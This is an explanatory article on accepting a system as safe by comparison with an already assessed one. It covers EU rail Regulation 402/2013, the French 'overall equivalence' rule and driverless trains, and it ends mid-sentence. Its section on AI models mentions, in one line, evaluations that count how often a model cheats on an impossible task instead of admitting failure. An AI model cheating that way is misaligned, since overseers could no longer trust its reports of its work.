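# Using comparison with an already assessed system in place of a new safety evaluation, from railways to AI models

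## Why regulators sometimes accept a comparison instead of a new assessment

In most regulated industries, a firm must show that a new system is safe enough before putting it into service. Usually the firm does a safety assessment, identifying what could go wrong and arguing that the remaining risks are low enough to accept. Regulators in several fields also accept a shorter argument that the new system closely resembles an existing one with a good record. European rail law sets out this method in some detail. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices have their own versions, as does the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for AI models.

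Suppose a railway has used an electronic interlocking at one junction for ten years without a dangerous failure, and now wants the same equipment at a second junction. (An interlocking stops signallers from setting two conflicting routes at once.) Few engineers would want to analyse the equipment again, because the circuits and software are the same. A second analysis would be expensive and would very probably produce the same findings. But the second junction may have a level crossing, faster trains, or staff who have never used the equipment, so it makes sense to focus the new assessment on those differences.

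The British Office of Rail and Road's guidance, *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024), does not require a railway to repeat a manufacturer's risk assessment when it installs a product that the manufacturer has already assessed and put on the market. The railway still has to check that the product suits the route and fits safely into what is already there.

Most of the following terms come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), the EU rule on how railways assess the risks of a change. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident, such as a green signal in front of an occupied stretch of track. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, so a grave hazard can carry little risk if it almost never arises. A safety requirement is a characteristic that the system must have, in its design, operation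 or maintenance, to meet a safety target. One example is that the signal turns red if the power fails. The system under assessment is the new or changed system. Engineers compare it with the reference system, an existing system proven in use to be acceptably safe.

A safety case is the documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. Signalling engineers often write it in layers. *EN 50129:2026*, a signalling standard from the European electrotechnical standards body CENELEC, covers both generic systems and systems for one specific application. The Irish rail regulator, CRR, lets a project's safety case refer to an existing one for the generic product, which avoids repeating the work.

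The second junction is an easy case, because the product is identical and only its surroundings differ. The railway industry calls this cross-acceptance. CENELEC's *CLC/TR 50506-1:2007* (2007), a guide since withdrawn, describes it as a safety authority's acceptance of a previously accepted system in a different environment or context. The firm has much more to prove when the new system is a different product that does a similar job.

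### Three ways to show that a risk is acceptable

European rail law allows three ways to show that the risk from a hazard is acceptable: following a recognised rule (a "code of practice"), comparing with a similar existing system, or estimating the risk directly ("explicit risk estimation"). The firm proposing the change chooses among them, and the independent assessment body that checks the work may not impose one.

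Dacre and Lane (2014), of the British rail safety organisation RSSB, give an example in *Managing Change* that goes through all three. They based it on real decisions, simplified to bring out the lessons. A railway has to install a footbridge at a station, and the hazard considered is a derailed train striking the bridge's supports.

The railway could follow a European structural standard that prescribes the forces a support must withstand if it stands within five metres of the centre line of the track. A bridge that meets the standard needs no further argument about this hazard, but designing for such large forces is expensive, and the railway doubts that the expense is worthwhile at this station.

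The railway could also compare this bridge with one of the simpler bridges it has recently built elsewhere, if one were similar enough to serve as the reference system. But trains pass this platform at a speed and on a curve that may make a strike more likely than at the other stations, so the railway concludes that none of its existing bridges is similar enough.

So the railway estimates the risk directly. It uses a published model in which a train derails, reaches the support and brings down the bridge, and a second train may then run into the wreckage. The model doesn't account for track curvature, so experts use their judgement to adjust the derailment figures, and the railway replaces some default values with British ones. It then converts the risk into money, using the official British value for preventing a death. The benefits of strengthening the supports come to about half the cost.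 But British law requires a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and given how uncertain the model is, the railway decides that it must strengthen them. It decides against a separate impact wall, whose benefits are worth a tenth of its extra cost.

That is a lot of work for one hazard at one station, and it depends on expert judgement at several points. A usable reference bridge would have saved the railway much of that work. Dacre and Lane add that bridge failures are so rare that years without one would be weak evidence of safety, so the railway would also have needed evidence that the reference bridge's designers had followed sound safety engineering.

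Engineers apply the three ways hazard by hazard, so a single project can use all of them. Comparison can also mean reusing an analysis that somebody has already done. *Collection of examples of risk assessments and of some possible tools* (Jovicic, 2009) describes how the German railway Deutsche Bahn used an already approved electronic interlocking to set the safety requirements for later ones. Its analysts first looked only at the interlocking's interfaces with the outside world, deliberately ignoring how it worked inside. At each interface, they considered two hazards: the interlocking could send a wrong output, or a correct input could be corrupted. They then used a diagram called a fault tree to trace each hazard back to the component failures that could cause it, and calculated how often the hazard would occur from the components' estimated failure rates. These hazard rates became the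 limits for future generations of interlocking, whatever their internal design.

### What makes comparison attractive, and what it assumes

Comparison appeals because it saves time and money. Dacre and Lane describe it as an efficient way to settle a hazard, and direct estimation as usually the slowest and most demanding of the three methods. Qualified risk assessors are also scarce, according to Jovicic's (2018) survey of how the rail rule was working, *Report on the return of Experience (REX)*. Jovicic thought that this shortage encouraged firms to class their changes as "not significant", which excuses them from the formal process. Fewer than 5% of changes went through it, though this figure is rough because only 38 of the 115 organisations consulted replied. For a regulator, the realistic alternative to a decent comparison may therefore be no formal assessment at all, rather than a thorough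 estimate.

Comparison also brings in evidence from real operation. An analyst can only estimate the risk of failures that somebody has thought of, whereas a system with years of service has been exposed to bad weather, tired staff and botched maintenance, whether or not anyone anticipated them. A new system has no such history. Jovicic's 2009 collection includes a German plan, never carried out, to run conventional lines by radio control alone. No recognised rule covered it and no similar system existed, so the analysts had to estimate the risk to passengers directly. They still based the limit for that risk largely on German statistics on accidents caused by existing signalling and control systems.

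The logic of a comparison fits on one line. Write $R_{\text{new}}$ for the risk of the system under assessment, $R_{\text{old}}$ for the risk of the reference system and $R_{\text{max}}$ for the highest acceptable risk. Direct estimation tries to show that $R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{max}}$. A comparison gets there in two moves:

$$R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{old}} \le R_{\text{max}}$$

The operating record and the earlier safety analysis support the right-hand inequality, and the similarity between the systems supports the left-hand one. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to put a number on any of the three quantities. The European Railway Agency (2022), in guidance on an earlier version of the rail rule, says that a firm need not define an explicit limit for the risk where a valid reference system covers the hazard.

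The argument from comparison works only if the old system is safe by present standards and the new system resembles it in the respects that can cause harm. The Agency warns in its guidance that a reference system may no longer qualify because its technology is out of date. Two trains with the same manufacturer and top speed may still differ in how well their brakes work.

The last condition is the easiest to get wrong, since nobody has a complete list of what causes harm. In another of Dacre and Lane's examples, a train operator removes the guards from its trains and leaves the driver to check the doors alone. A second operator has done this for three years with similar trains on comparable lines, and the first settles many of its hazards by comparison. It also looks at each platform separately and runs test trains for six months. Once the service begins, the main problem is that the monitors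 are hard to see in some sunlight, because similar trains and lines did not guarantee similar light on every screen. The operator fits colour screens and hoods against the glare, and incident reports fall by 80% between the six-month and twelve-month reviews.

### AI models and the same question

An AI model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from data, whereas conventional software does mainly what its written instructions specify. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) draws this contrast for learned components in cars, trains and aircraft, but it applies to AI models generally. The program starts with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a procedure uses examples to adjust the parameters little by little so that the outputs come closer to the wanted ones. A language model learns in this way to predict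 the next piece of a text, and further training enables it to answer questions, write software or carry out tasks on a computer.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For language models, engineers often estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Two models can have the same training compute even if they learned from quite different data.

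A safety evaluation is a set of tests meant to find out whether a model could cause serious harm, and how. Some tests measure capability, which is what the model is able to do. Testers may, for example, try as hard as they can to get it to break into a computer network. Other tests measure propensity, which is what the model tends to do when it has a choice. Testers might give it a task it can't complete honestly and count how often it cheats instead of admitting failure. A model's capability doesn't determine how often it misbehaves, so one kind of result can't replace the other.

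Thorough evaluations take specialists, computing time and often weeks of work. Developers usually follow a large model with a smaller and cheaper one, a version tuned for programming, and an update a few months later with some further training. Many of these models share most of their design and data, and some start from the same parameters. Much as with the railway's second junction, the developer has to ask whether every model needs the full evaluation or whether the results for the first can carry over. The EU's Code of Practice allows results to carry over under certain conditions, excusing a "similarly safe or safer model" from some duties.

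Comparison requires more care with an updated AI model than with the second interlocking at the junction. The second interlocking is the same product as the first, and engineers can confirm this by inspecting its circuits and reading its code. An updated AI model has different parameters, and nobody can yet determine from them everything the model will do. Delseny and colleagues also point out that learning involves chance, whereas classical software is essentially deterministic. Even a second training run on the same data can produce a somewhat different model.

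### The four steps of a comparison

Whether the subject is an interlocking or a language model, an argument of this kind involves the same four steps.

1. Choose a reference. The firm needs an existing system that is acceptably safe today, and that it knows well enough to compare with. Dacre and Lane recommend a good working relationship with whoever runs the reference system, because much of the useful knowledge sits with those people. For AI models the choice is awkward, as developers may replace a model before it has built up much of a record.

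2. Test the likeness. This means going through the hazards and asking, for each, whether the two systems are alike in what gives rise to it. The Office of Rail and Road is clear that a firm using a reference system still has to identify hazards, since otherwise it cannot tell whether the reference covers them. The footbridge failed at this step.

3. Deal with the differences. Rail engineers call each difference a deviation. Some turn out to be harmless, but the firm has to show that. For the others it can bring in a second reference system, follow a recognised rule or estimate the risk directly, and add safety measures where the new system would otherwise be worse than the old. If the deviations pile up, the comparison has little left to do, and the firm may as well assess the whole system afresh.

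4. Keep checking afterwards. The operator of the driver-only trains found the glare because it went on monitoring after the service had started. The reference system needs watching too: the Office of Rail and Road expects firms to count its unsafe failures against its hours of operation, and to check that the resulting rate is no worse than the original assessment assumed. If it is worse, the firm has to look again at every system that it accepted by comparison with that one.

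## How the European rail rule on reference systems works

The European rail rule is Regulation 402/2013, which has applied since May 2015, when it replaced a 2009 version. The European Commission meant it to open up the market for rail services as well as to keep trains safe. If every country assesses changes by the same procedure, a firm that has completed it in one country should not have to repeat it in another. The regulation covers technical changes such as a new signalling system, operational changes such as a different way of dispatching trains, and organisational changes that could affect operation or maintenance.

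The regulation calls whoever makes the change the proposer. This may be a train operator, the company that runs the track, a maintenance company or a manufacturer seeking approval. The proposer is responsible throughout. It decides whether the full procedure applies, picks the reference system, argues the case, and finally signs a declaration that it has controlled every identified hazard to an acceptable level.

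### Deciding whether a change is significant

The full procedure applies only to "significant" changes. A change with no effect on safety doesn't need it. If the change does affect safety, and the country has no rule of its own on the matter, the proposer uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is significant. Article 4 of the European Commission's regulation lists six criteria:

- failure consequence, meaning the credible worst case if the system fails, given the safety barriers that exist outside it;
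- novelty, both to the railway sector and to the organisation making the change;
- complexity;
- monitoring, or rather the inability to keep watch on the change throughout its life and step in;
- reversibility, which likewise counts against a change that the proposer could not undo;
- additionality, meaning the combined effect of this change and other recent ones to the same system that the proposer judged not significant.

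Additionality can reveal a large change that a railway makes in small steps. Novelty also includes technology that is new only to the railway adopting it, such as an interlocking used all over Europe that its staff have never worked with.

The regulation has no weights or thresholds for combining the six criteria, so two careful proposers can disagree about whether the same change is significant. The 2009 collection of examples by Jovicic, written for the earlier version of the rule, gives some idea of which changes count. A change involving the telephone message for controlling a level crossing is not significant. The significant changes include replacing a trackside signalling loop with radio, moving to trains with only a driver on board, and changing drivers' hours, so a change can evidently be significant even if the equipment stays the same.

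A proposer who decides that a change is not significant only has to keep documents justifying that decision, and needs no independent assessment body. But the Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS, 2021) said in answers to webinar questions that a firm must systematically identify and control the risks of any safety-related change, significant or not. It also warned that a firm might have to revise its decision as the design develops, because it makes that decision with only a preliminary system description and risk assessment.

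This step already involves a kind of comparison. A change that closely copies something familiar will score low on novelty and probably on complexity, so the proposer may well class it as not significant. The closest copies can therefore leave the procedure before anyone checks them against the conditions on reference systems.

### Identifying hazards and choosing a method

A proposer with a significant change first describes the system's purpose, functions, boundary, interfaces and surroundings, its existing safety measures, and the assumptions that limit the assessment. Without this description, nobody could compare two level crossings, because it would be unclear whether "the crossing" includes the road approach, the signaller and the barrier maintenance.

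A competent team then identifies all reasonably foreseeable hazards and enters them in a hazard record, which also lists the safety measures for each hazard and who is responsible for controlling it. The team can set a hazard aside if its risk is so small that no further measure would be reasonable, but it must justify this in a way that an assessment body can check. It must also make sure that these small risks together do not exceed a defined proportion of the overall risk.

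If a reference system controls the risk, point 2.2.6 of Annex I of the European Commission's regulation lets the team limit hazard identification to checking that the reference is relevant and finding the deviations from it. This step accounts for much of the time that a comparison saves, but the team still needs a list of hazards to check the reference against.

The proposer then chooses among the three methods (a code of practice, comparison or explicit risk estimation) and must show that it has applied the chosen one adequately. For electronic systems, explicit risk estimation brings in numerical design targets. If the failure of a technical function could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the target is at most one failure per billion operating hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous running. If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least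 one, the target is at most one failure per ten million hours. A proposer with a valid reference system does not have to add an explicit estimate, and so can skip this calculation, for the hazards that the reference covers.

### The four conditions on a reference system

Point 2.4.2 sets four minimum conditions, and a reference system has to meet all of them.

A reference system must have been proven in use to have an acceptable safety level, and it "would therefore still qualify for approval" in the country where the proposer wants to make the change. It is safer to read these as two separate tests, even though "therefore" suggests that passing the first guarantees the second, because a crossing from 1970 may have a spotless record and still break current rules. A Spanish system can serve as the reference for a project in Poland only if the Polish authorities would approve it. The regulation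 doesn't specify how long the record must be, although a few years without accidents reveal little about the risk of rare ones.

The reference must also have similar functions and interfaces. The European Commission defines interfaces as all points of interaction during a system's life, including operation and maintenance, where different organisations have to manage risks together. If two crossings have identical equipment, but the track company maintains one and an outside contractor maintains the other, their interfaces differ under this definition. The proposer should then look at what happens when the contractor finds a fault.

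The last two requirements are that the reference system is used under similar operating and environmental conditions to the system being assessed. The regulation does not define either kind of condition. Operating conditions presumably include train speeds, traffic and staff procedures. Environmental conditions probably include heat, shocks, vibration and electromagnetic interference, which the regulation gives as examples in its part on describing the system.

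The four conditions concern what a system does and where it does it, and they don't require a similar design. That is why the German analysts could ignore the internal design of their approved interlocking when they used it to set limits for later ones. The lack of a design requirement also means that meeting the conditions can't be enough, because two machines with the same function can fail in very different ways.

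### What the proposer gains, and what it owes for deviations

If a reference system meets the conditions, the risks from the hazards it covers count as acceptable. The proposer can derive safety requirements for those hazards from the reference system's safety analyses or safety records, and enters them in the hazard record. Before the new system goes into service, each organisation responsible for a requirement must demonstrate that the system meets it, and an assessment body checks the demonstration.

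The hazard rates from the German interlocking are requirements of this kind. A manufacturer with a completely different design could use them, but would need its own evidence that the design met them.

If the system under assessment deviates from the reference system, point 2.4.4 of the European Commission's regulation requires the proposer to show that the new system is at least as safe as the reference. The proposer can do this with another reference system, a code of practice or explicit risk estimation. If the proposer can't show this, point 2.4.5 requires additional safety measures for the deviations. The proposer must identify those measures using a code of practice or explicit risk estimation, not another reference system.

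The standard here is the reference system's own level of safety, which may be well above the legal minimum. In the notation of the previous section, a system with

$$R_{\text{old}} < R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{max}}$$

has an acceptable risk but fails the comparison. The proposer can add safety measures, or it can give up the comparison for that hazard and argue from an explicit estimate, since the choice of method is free. With a very safe reference, comparison may well be the harder route. This strictness makes sense if nobody has put numbers on the risks. Without them, nobody knows how much room there is between the old system's risk and the limit, and so nobody can say how much of it a slightly worse system would use up.

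### An invented example: copying a level crossing

Suppose a railway has an automatic level crossing on a line where trains run at up to 100 km/h. A detector 750 m before the crossing registers each approaching train and starts the warning. Red lights flash for 7 seconds, then half-barriers, which block only the entry side of the road, take 8 seconds to come down. At 100 km/h, a train covers the 750 m in 27 seconds, so the barriers have been down for 12 seconds when it arrives. The crossing has an excellent record over many years and would still get approval today. The railway now wants to install the same crossing on a line where trains run at 160 km/h.

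The functions, interfaces, climate and kind of road are the same. The regulation also requires similar operating conditions, but it leaves open whether 160 km/h is "similar" to 100 km/h. A strict assessment body might conclude that the old crossing can't be a reference system, while a more lenient one might accept it and treat the difference in speed as a deviation.

It helps to go hazard by hazard. One hazard is that the controller ignores a signal from the detector and leaves the barriers up. How often that happens has little to do with the speed of the trains, so the old crossing is good evidence about it. Another hazard is that a train arrives before the road is clear, and here speed matters directly. The warning time $t$ is the detector's distance $d$ divided by the train's speed $v$. For a straight copy of the crossing,

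$$t = \frac{d}{v} = \frac{750\ \text{m}}{44.4\ \text{m/s}} \approx 17\ \text{s}$$

The lights and barriers take 15 of those seconds, so the barriers would be down for only about 2 seconds before the train came through. To keep the old warning time, the railway has to move the detector:

$$d = v\,t = 44.4\ \text{m/s} \times 27\ \text{s} \approx 1{,}200\ \text{m}$$

The requirement of 27 seconds' warning transfers to the new line, but the distance of 750 m does not, because it was only a way to meet that requirement at one particular speed. An engineer who copied the drawings would match every component but carry over the distance instead of the warning time.

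As a side effect of moving the detector, the slow trains on the new line will set off the warning much earlier.

| | Detector distance | Warning at the line's top speed | Warning for a train at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing crossing, 100 km/h line | 750 m | 27 s | 45 s |
| Straight copy, 160 km/h line | 750 m | 17 s | 45 s |
| Detector moved, 160 km/h line | 1,200 m | 27 s | 72 s |

Car drivers who wait more than a minute with no train in sight may be tempted to drive round the half-barriers. A train at 160 km/h also has more than two and a half times the energy of the same train at 100 km/h, which makes a collision with a car worse for the people on the train. The 27 seconds are necessary, but they aren't enough to show that the new crossing is at least as safe as the old one.

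The railway might find another crossing that has operated safely at 160 km/h with a similar mix of trains, and use that as a second reference system. It might also follow a national rule for crossings at this speed, or estimate the risk. If none of these shows the same level of safety, it has to add a safety measure, such as a detector that measures each train's speed and delays the warning for slow ones, or barriers across the whole road.

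### The assessment body and recognition in other countries

An assessment body examines every significant change. It must understand the change thoroughly, assess how the proposer managed safety and quality, and report on how the procedure was applied and on its results. It must be accredited or officially recognised for this work. It may be a department of the proposer's own company if it is independent and competent enough. In some cases, the national safety authority can act as the assessment body.

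An assessment body can't make a proposer estimate a risk instead of comparing the system with a reference, but it can report that the chosen reference fails one of the four conditions. Under the European Commission's regulation, the proposer decides how to respond to the report's conclusions and must justify and document any disagreement. The report still matters to the national safety authority, because the authority may not demand further checks or analyses unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk.

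Michiels and Spanhoff (2025) set out the case for revising the rule in *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review*, written on behalf of the EU Agency for Railways (formerly the European Railway Agency). They record a complaint from CER, an association of European railway companies, that assessment bodies often report on whether the proposer followed the method correctly but say too little about the results. CER thinks the bodies may be trying to avoid responsibility for the outcome. In the level crossing example, an assessment body might confirm that the railway had considered all four conditions without judging whether 160 km/h was similar to 100 km/h. The Agency now provides a standard template for the reports, included in the guidance on its *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment* page. Assessment bodies apply recommendations of this kind under a voluntary memorandum.

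An assessment can also be recognised in other countries. Under Article 15(5), once a system has been assessed and accepted under the procedure, another assessment body that assesses the same system may not call the report into question. The proposer must first show that the system will work under the "same functional, operational and environmental conditions" as before, and that the earlier assessment used equivalent criteria for acceptable risk.

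A reference system needs only similar functions and conditions, but recognition under Article 15(5) requires the same ones. The stricter requirement makes sense because a new system that is compared with a reference system still gets its own assessment, in which somebody can ask about the deviations. Under recognition, whatever the old report covers isn't assessed again, so a deviation that the proposer overlooked might go into service unexamined. The invented crossing could earn recognition in a neighbouring country on another 100 km/h line with the same traffic and climate, but on the 160 km/h line it could at most serve as a reference system. A proposer that doesn't need recognition elsewhere may use an assessment body that meets lighter requirements if the national safety authority agrees.

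### How the rule works in practice

Few changes go through this process. Michiels and Spanhoff repeat the figure that fewer than 5% of changes are significant, and add that most of those are technical. The figure comes from the 2017 survey described in the previous section, which drew few responses. Michiels and Spanhoff acknowledge the survey's age and low response but still consider its conclusions mostly right. Their Agency has had plenty of contact with the industry since then, having issued more than 200 safety certificates from 2019 onwards. It seems reasonable to accept that significant changes are rare, but unwise to rely on the exact figure.

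Most changes on a railway are small, so a low share is not alarming in itself. It is more worrying that proposers try to avoid the procedure. According to Michiels and Spanhoff, they concentrate on showing that a change is not significant when they should be assessing its risks. Cost and time are part of the reason, and some proposers may not see the use of an independent assessment. Avoiding the procedure this way is partly self-defeating, because properly showing that a safety-related change is not significant already requires a formal risk assessment.

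Companies also find the criteria hard to apply to operational and organisational changes. Only a small minority, usually those with more experience of risk management, understand the method well and apply it correctly. Most of the others are more comfortable following rules. Jovicic had earlier attributed some of the difficulty to inexperience, since many firms had not yet used the method long enough to "learn by doing". He recommended collecting objective evidence of real weaknesses before amending the regulation.

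Michiels and Spanhoff suggest several remedies. For example, a proposer might involve an assessment body once a year instead of for each change. They say a scoring matrix could make decisions on significance more uniform, but elsewhere they advise against specific thresholds, which firms might misapply. Their most far-reaching idea is to use the Annex I procedure for risk assessment generally, whether or not a change is significant, and to decide separately whether to involve an assessment body. The four conditions would then apply to many comparisons that firms now make by any method they choose.

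EU law has already moved partly away from the significance test for rolling stock. A later regulation, 2018/545, requires an applicant for vehicle authorisation to identify and meet all the essential requirements, a process called requirements capture. The Czech rail authority, Drážní úřad, explains in *CSM (Common Safety Method)* that the applicant must always supply an independent safety assessment report, however minor the applicant considers the change. The authority believes the significance test is gradually being phased out for vehicles, and complains that Regulation 2018/545 and Regulation 402/2013 overlap and in some respects contradict each other. Regulation 402/2013 still applies in full to track and other fixed installations.

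### The planned revision, and Great Britain

The February 2025 review prepared for a revision of this regulation and several related ones. Michiels and Spanhoff did not propose changing the procedure in Annex I, so the four conditions will probably remain. EIM's *Sector letter to DG MOVE on ERA CSM Review Vision Document* (2025), an industry letter to the Commission's transport department, opposed extending the method to cybersecurity, occupational health or environmental risks. It favoured a simpler process that more firms would use, and more uniform methods among assessment bodies.

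The Commission presented a draft mandate for the revision to a committee of member states on 24 February 2026. The Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, reports in *Rapport möte nr 108 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet inom järnväg* (2026) that the Commission wanted to improve and simplify the rules without rebuilding them, and proposed giving the EU Agency for Railways two years to do the work. One country wanted the EU to set common thresholds and frequency tables instead of letting operators and national authorities choose their own. OTIF, an intergovernmental organisation for international rail transport, pointed out that the method does not seem designed for firms that face the same risk to use jointly. It gave the example of new digital automatic couplers for freight wagons, where a collective assessment could avoid duplicated work and conflicting safety measures.

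The committee approved the mandate by consensus on 24 June 2026, according to Transportstyrelsen's *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (2026). The mandate covers clearer definitions of significant and non-significant changes, and an analysis of the role of assessment bodies. One country worried that a "harmonised process" would mean a single process for everyone, and the Commission replied that it intended to harmonise only the basic principles. If the Agency takes the proposed two years, a new regulation is unlikely before the second half of 2028, and proposers have to work with the present text until then.

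Great Britain kept the method when it left the EU, and ORR's guidance still cites Regulation 402/2013 as its source. RSSB's *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* now refers to the legislation in force since the exit, but RSSB made no material changes to the guidance. A British firm that relies on a reference system therefore takes essentially the same steps as a French or German one. The British and EU versions may come to differ, since an EU revision will not automatically apply in Britain.

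Britain reviewed its rules separately in 2025. ORR's *Impact of ROGS* summarises the review, which covered the main rail safety regulations and the common safety methods that support them, and found that the regulations were working well. It proposed two amendments, which concern annual safety reports and safety certificates and do not change the risk assessment method. ORR also promised new guidance by the end of 2026 on how existing duties apply to digital technology, including AI. In an April 2026 note, RSSB said it expected an updated version of the regulation and planned to review its own guidance afterwards, towards the end of the year.

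## The French rule of overall equivalence and its use for driverless trains

French law on metros and tramways requires a system as a whole to be at least as safe as what already exists, whereas European law deals with a system's hazards one at a time. The French rule was formerly called GAMAB, for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), and Global Railway Review, a trade magazine, uses that name for comparison with an equivalent reference system. French guidance now calls the rule GAME, for *globalement au moins équivalent*, or overall equivalence.

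### What the rule compares, and who decides

The current wording is in Article 3 of the French government's *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* (2017), which covers new guided transport systems, such as metros and tramways, and changes to existing ones. The overall level of safety for passengers, staff and third parties, such as pedestrians and car drivers, must be at least equivalent to the existing level or to that of comparable systems. In both cases, the applicant must take account of experience in service and progress in good engineering practice, so matching an outdated tramway isn't enough.

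A separate decree for the main rail network, the French government's *Décret n° 2019-525 du 27 mai 2019* (2019), requires track managers to apply Regulation 402/2013 when they change their operating rules. Some local passenger lines come under both approaches. The French government's *Décret n° 2022-664 du 25 avril 2022* (2022) requires the line as a whole to be at least as safe as before, or as safe as comparable lines, and applicants for a new authorisation must show this using the risk assessment principles of Regulation 402/2013. Overall equivalence can therefore be the goal even where engineers assess each hazard separately.

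STRMTG, the state's technical service for guided transport and ski lifts, explains in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) how to apply the rule. The guide isn't binding, but following it creates a presumption that a project complies. An applicant has to show that it has dealt adequately with each identified risk. It also has to show that it has managed safety across the whole system, including where subsystems meet, because trams, signals and track that are each safe can still make an unsafe tramway if they work badly together.

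The guide allows the same three methods as European Regulation 402/2013, but it ranks them, while the regulation lets the proposer choose freely. Under the guide, an applicant should first look for a relevant technical standard and should consider comparison only if there is none. The applicant can choose explicit risk analysis, and must use it for innovations that have no reference system.

A reference system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. STRMTG expects metros to be compared with metros and tramways with tramways, preferably recent ones. The applicant must also justify its claim to have found every deviation from the reference system. STRMTG considers that there is often no comparable system for the way a tramway fits into city streets, because traffic, speeds and road users vary so much from place to place.

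The local transport authority applies for approval and chooses an independent qualified body to evaluate the project. Nobody may evaluate a system that they helped to design, build or run in the previous five years. The prefect, the state's local representative, makes the final decision with advice from STRMTG and other state services. The prefect must approve a preliminary safety file before construction starts and authorise the system before it opens. If the prefect doesn't answer within three months of receiving a complete file, that counts as a refusal.

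### An example with two hazards

Suppose a city wants to replace its trams. The new trams have better door sensors, but they are quieter and accelerate faster, so they are more likely to hit pedestrians. Each score in this invented example is the number of serious casualties that engineers expect over ten years.

| Hazard | Old trams | New trams | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors close on a passenger | 4 | 1 | −3 |
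| Tram strikes a pedestrian | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | −1 |

Write $R_{\text{old},i}$ and $R_{\text{new},i}$ for the old and new risk from hazard $i$. In its simplest form, overall equivalence requires

$$\sum_i R_{\text{new},i} \le \sum_i R_{\text{old},i}$$

The new trams pass this test, since 9 is less than 10. A hazard-by-hazard comparison requires

$$R_{\text{new},i} \le R_{\text{old},i} \quad \text{for every } i$$

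The new trams fail here because 8 is more than 6. Any system that passes the hazard-by-hazard test also passes the overall one, but the reverse isn't true.

Under the European rule, the proposer would have to either reduce the 8 to 6, which would cut the total to 7, or show by explicit estimation that a risk of 8 is acceptable in itself.

In France, the city couldn't submit just the two totals either, because STRMTG considers a purely numerical demonstration inappropriate for a whole system, which involves too many factors. STRMTG does let applicants offset a weakness in one part of the design with a gain in another, or make it acceptable with an operating measure such as a lower speed limit, if they can justify it.

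It also limits offsets in two ways. A gain on individual accidents, such as a tram hitting a pedestrian, can't make up for a weakness on collective ones, such as derailments, collisions and fires. If the second hazard in the table were a collision between two trams, the city couldn't offset it with better doors. The city also can't count the lives it saves by drawing people out of their cars.

### Should a gain on one hazard make up for a loss on another?

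The case for offsets is that fewer people get hurt. If the city can't make the new trams safer for pedestrians at a reasonable cost, and a strict rule leads it to keep the old ones, there will be one more serious casualty every ten years. Many safety improvements also introduce new risks. At a level crossing, barriers across the whole road stop drivers from weaving around them, but they can trap a car on the track. A rule against any increase in any hazard would make such improvements harder to approve.

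Offsets are sensitive to errors in the figures. The net gain of 1 in the example is a small difference between two larger changes, so it disappears if the true figure for pedestrians is 9 instead of 8, an error of only an eighth. A hazard-by-hazard comparison needs only a judgement about which system is worse on each hazard, whereas a total requires a common scale and reasonably accurate figures, which removes much of the convenience of using a reference system.

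Who bears the added risk also matters. Passengers get all the benefit of the safer doors, while pedestrians, who may never ride the tram, suffer the two extra casualties. If both hazards affected the same passengers, each would be safer overall and have little reason to object. Article 3 of the French government's 2017 decree names passengers, staff and third parties but doesn't specify whether safety may fall for one group if it rises for another. It seems fairer to allow offsets more readily within a group than between groups, and to expect the city to do more for the pedestrians before it relies on the total.

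STRMTG justifies treating collective accidents separately by their severity and the public's aversion to them. Severity alone is a weak reason, since a score based on expected casualties already counts ten deaths in one crash as ten. Giving such a crash extra weight is a choice about what kinds of accident a society will tolerate, and it can mean accepting more total casualties.

The ban on counting the safety gain from people switching from cars is easier to defend. Driving is so much more dangerous than taking a tram that almost any tramway could pass if its operator counted the difference, and STRMTG expects that this would make future systems less safe. The ban has a downside if a stricter standard delays a tramway and people keep driving in the meantime. STRMTG's guide for driverless road transport, *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), keeps the ban, but its discussion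 of offsets doesn't repeat the limit on collective accidents.

### A train driver as the reference system

Offsets are hard to avoid when a machine replaces a person, because they tend to be good at different things. Metros already run without drivers, but on main lines people, cars and fallen trees can get onto the track, and fencing off the whole network would cost too much. A driverless train there has to detect obstacles itself. In *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, Tagiew (2023), who works at the German government's rail research centre, DZSF, expects this to take an AI system that combines several kinds of sensor.

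Engineers have begun to try such systems on real trains. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) describes a Dutch trial of driverless stabling (moving trains to and from the tracks where they park). The train detected signals and obstacles with stereo cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Staff at a centre in Utrecht could drive it remotely if the automatic system could not handle a situation.

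Tagiew found no standard for how well a train must detect obstacles, so the proposer can't follow a recognised rule. This leaves explicit risk estimation or comparison with a human driver. Both require data on how well the machine detects obstacles in all relevant conditions. An explicit estimate also requires the timetable, the shape of the route, the train's brakes and load, the number of passengers, how well people can hear the horn, how often obstacles appear and what happens when the train hits one. For a comparison, the proposer can replace most of this with data on how well drivers detect obstacles, as long as the route and the train stay the same.

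Regulation 402/2013 requires a reference system to have similar functions and interfaces. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) interprets this as allowing a simplified approval for computer vision if its functions and interfaces are similar to those of the driver it replaces. Tagiew and Balaji add that the machine takes over only a limited set of the driver's mental tasks. They consider obstacle detection the hardest of these tasks, and say it is difficult to compare because few measurements of drivers exist.

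### What has to be measured

A train can't steer around an obstacle. All that a driver or a machine can do is brake and sound the horn, and how much either helps depends on how early it starts. Tagiew takes the example of a train travelling at 130 km/h towards a car stuck on the track. If the train slows by 1 m/s every second, its stopping distance is

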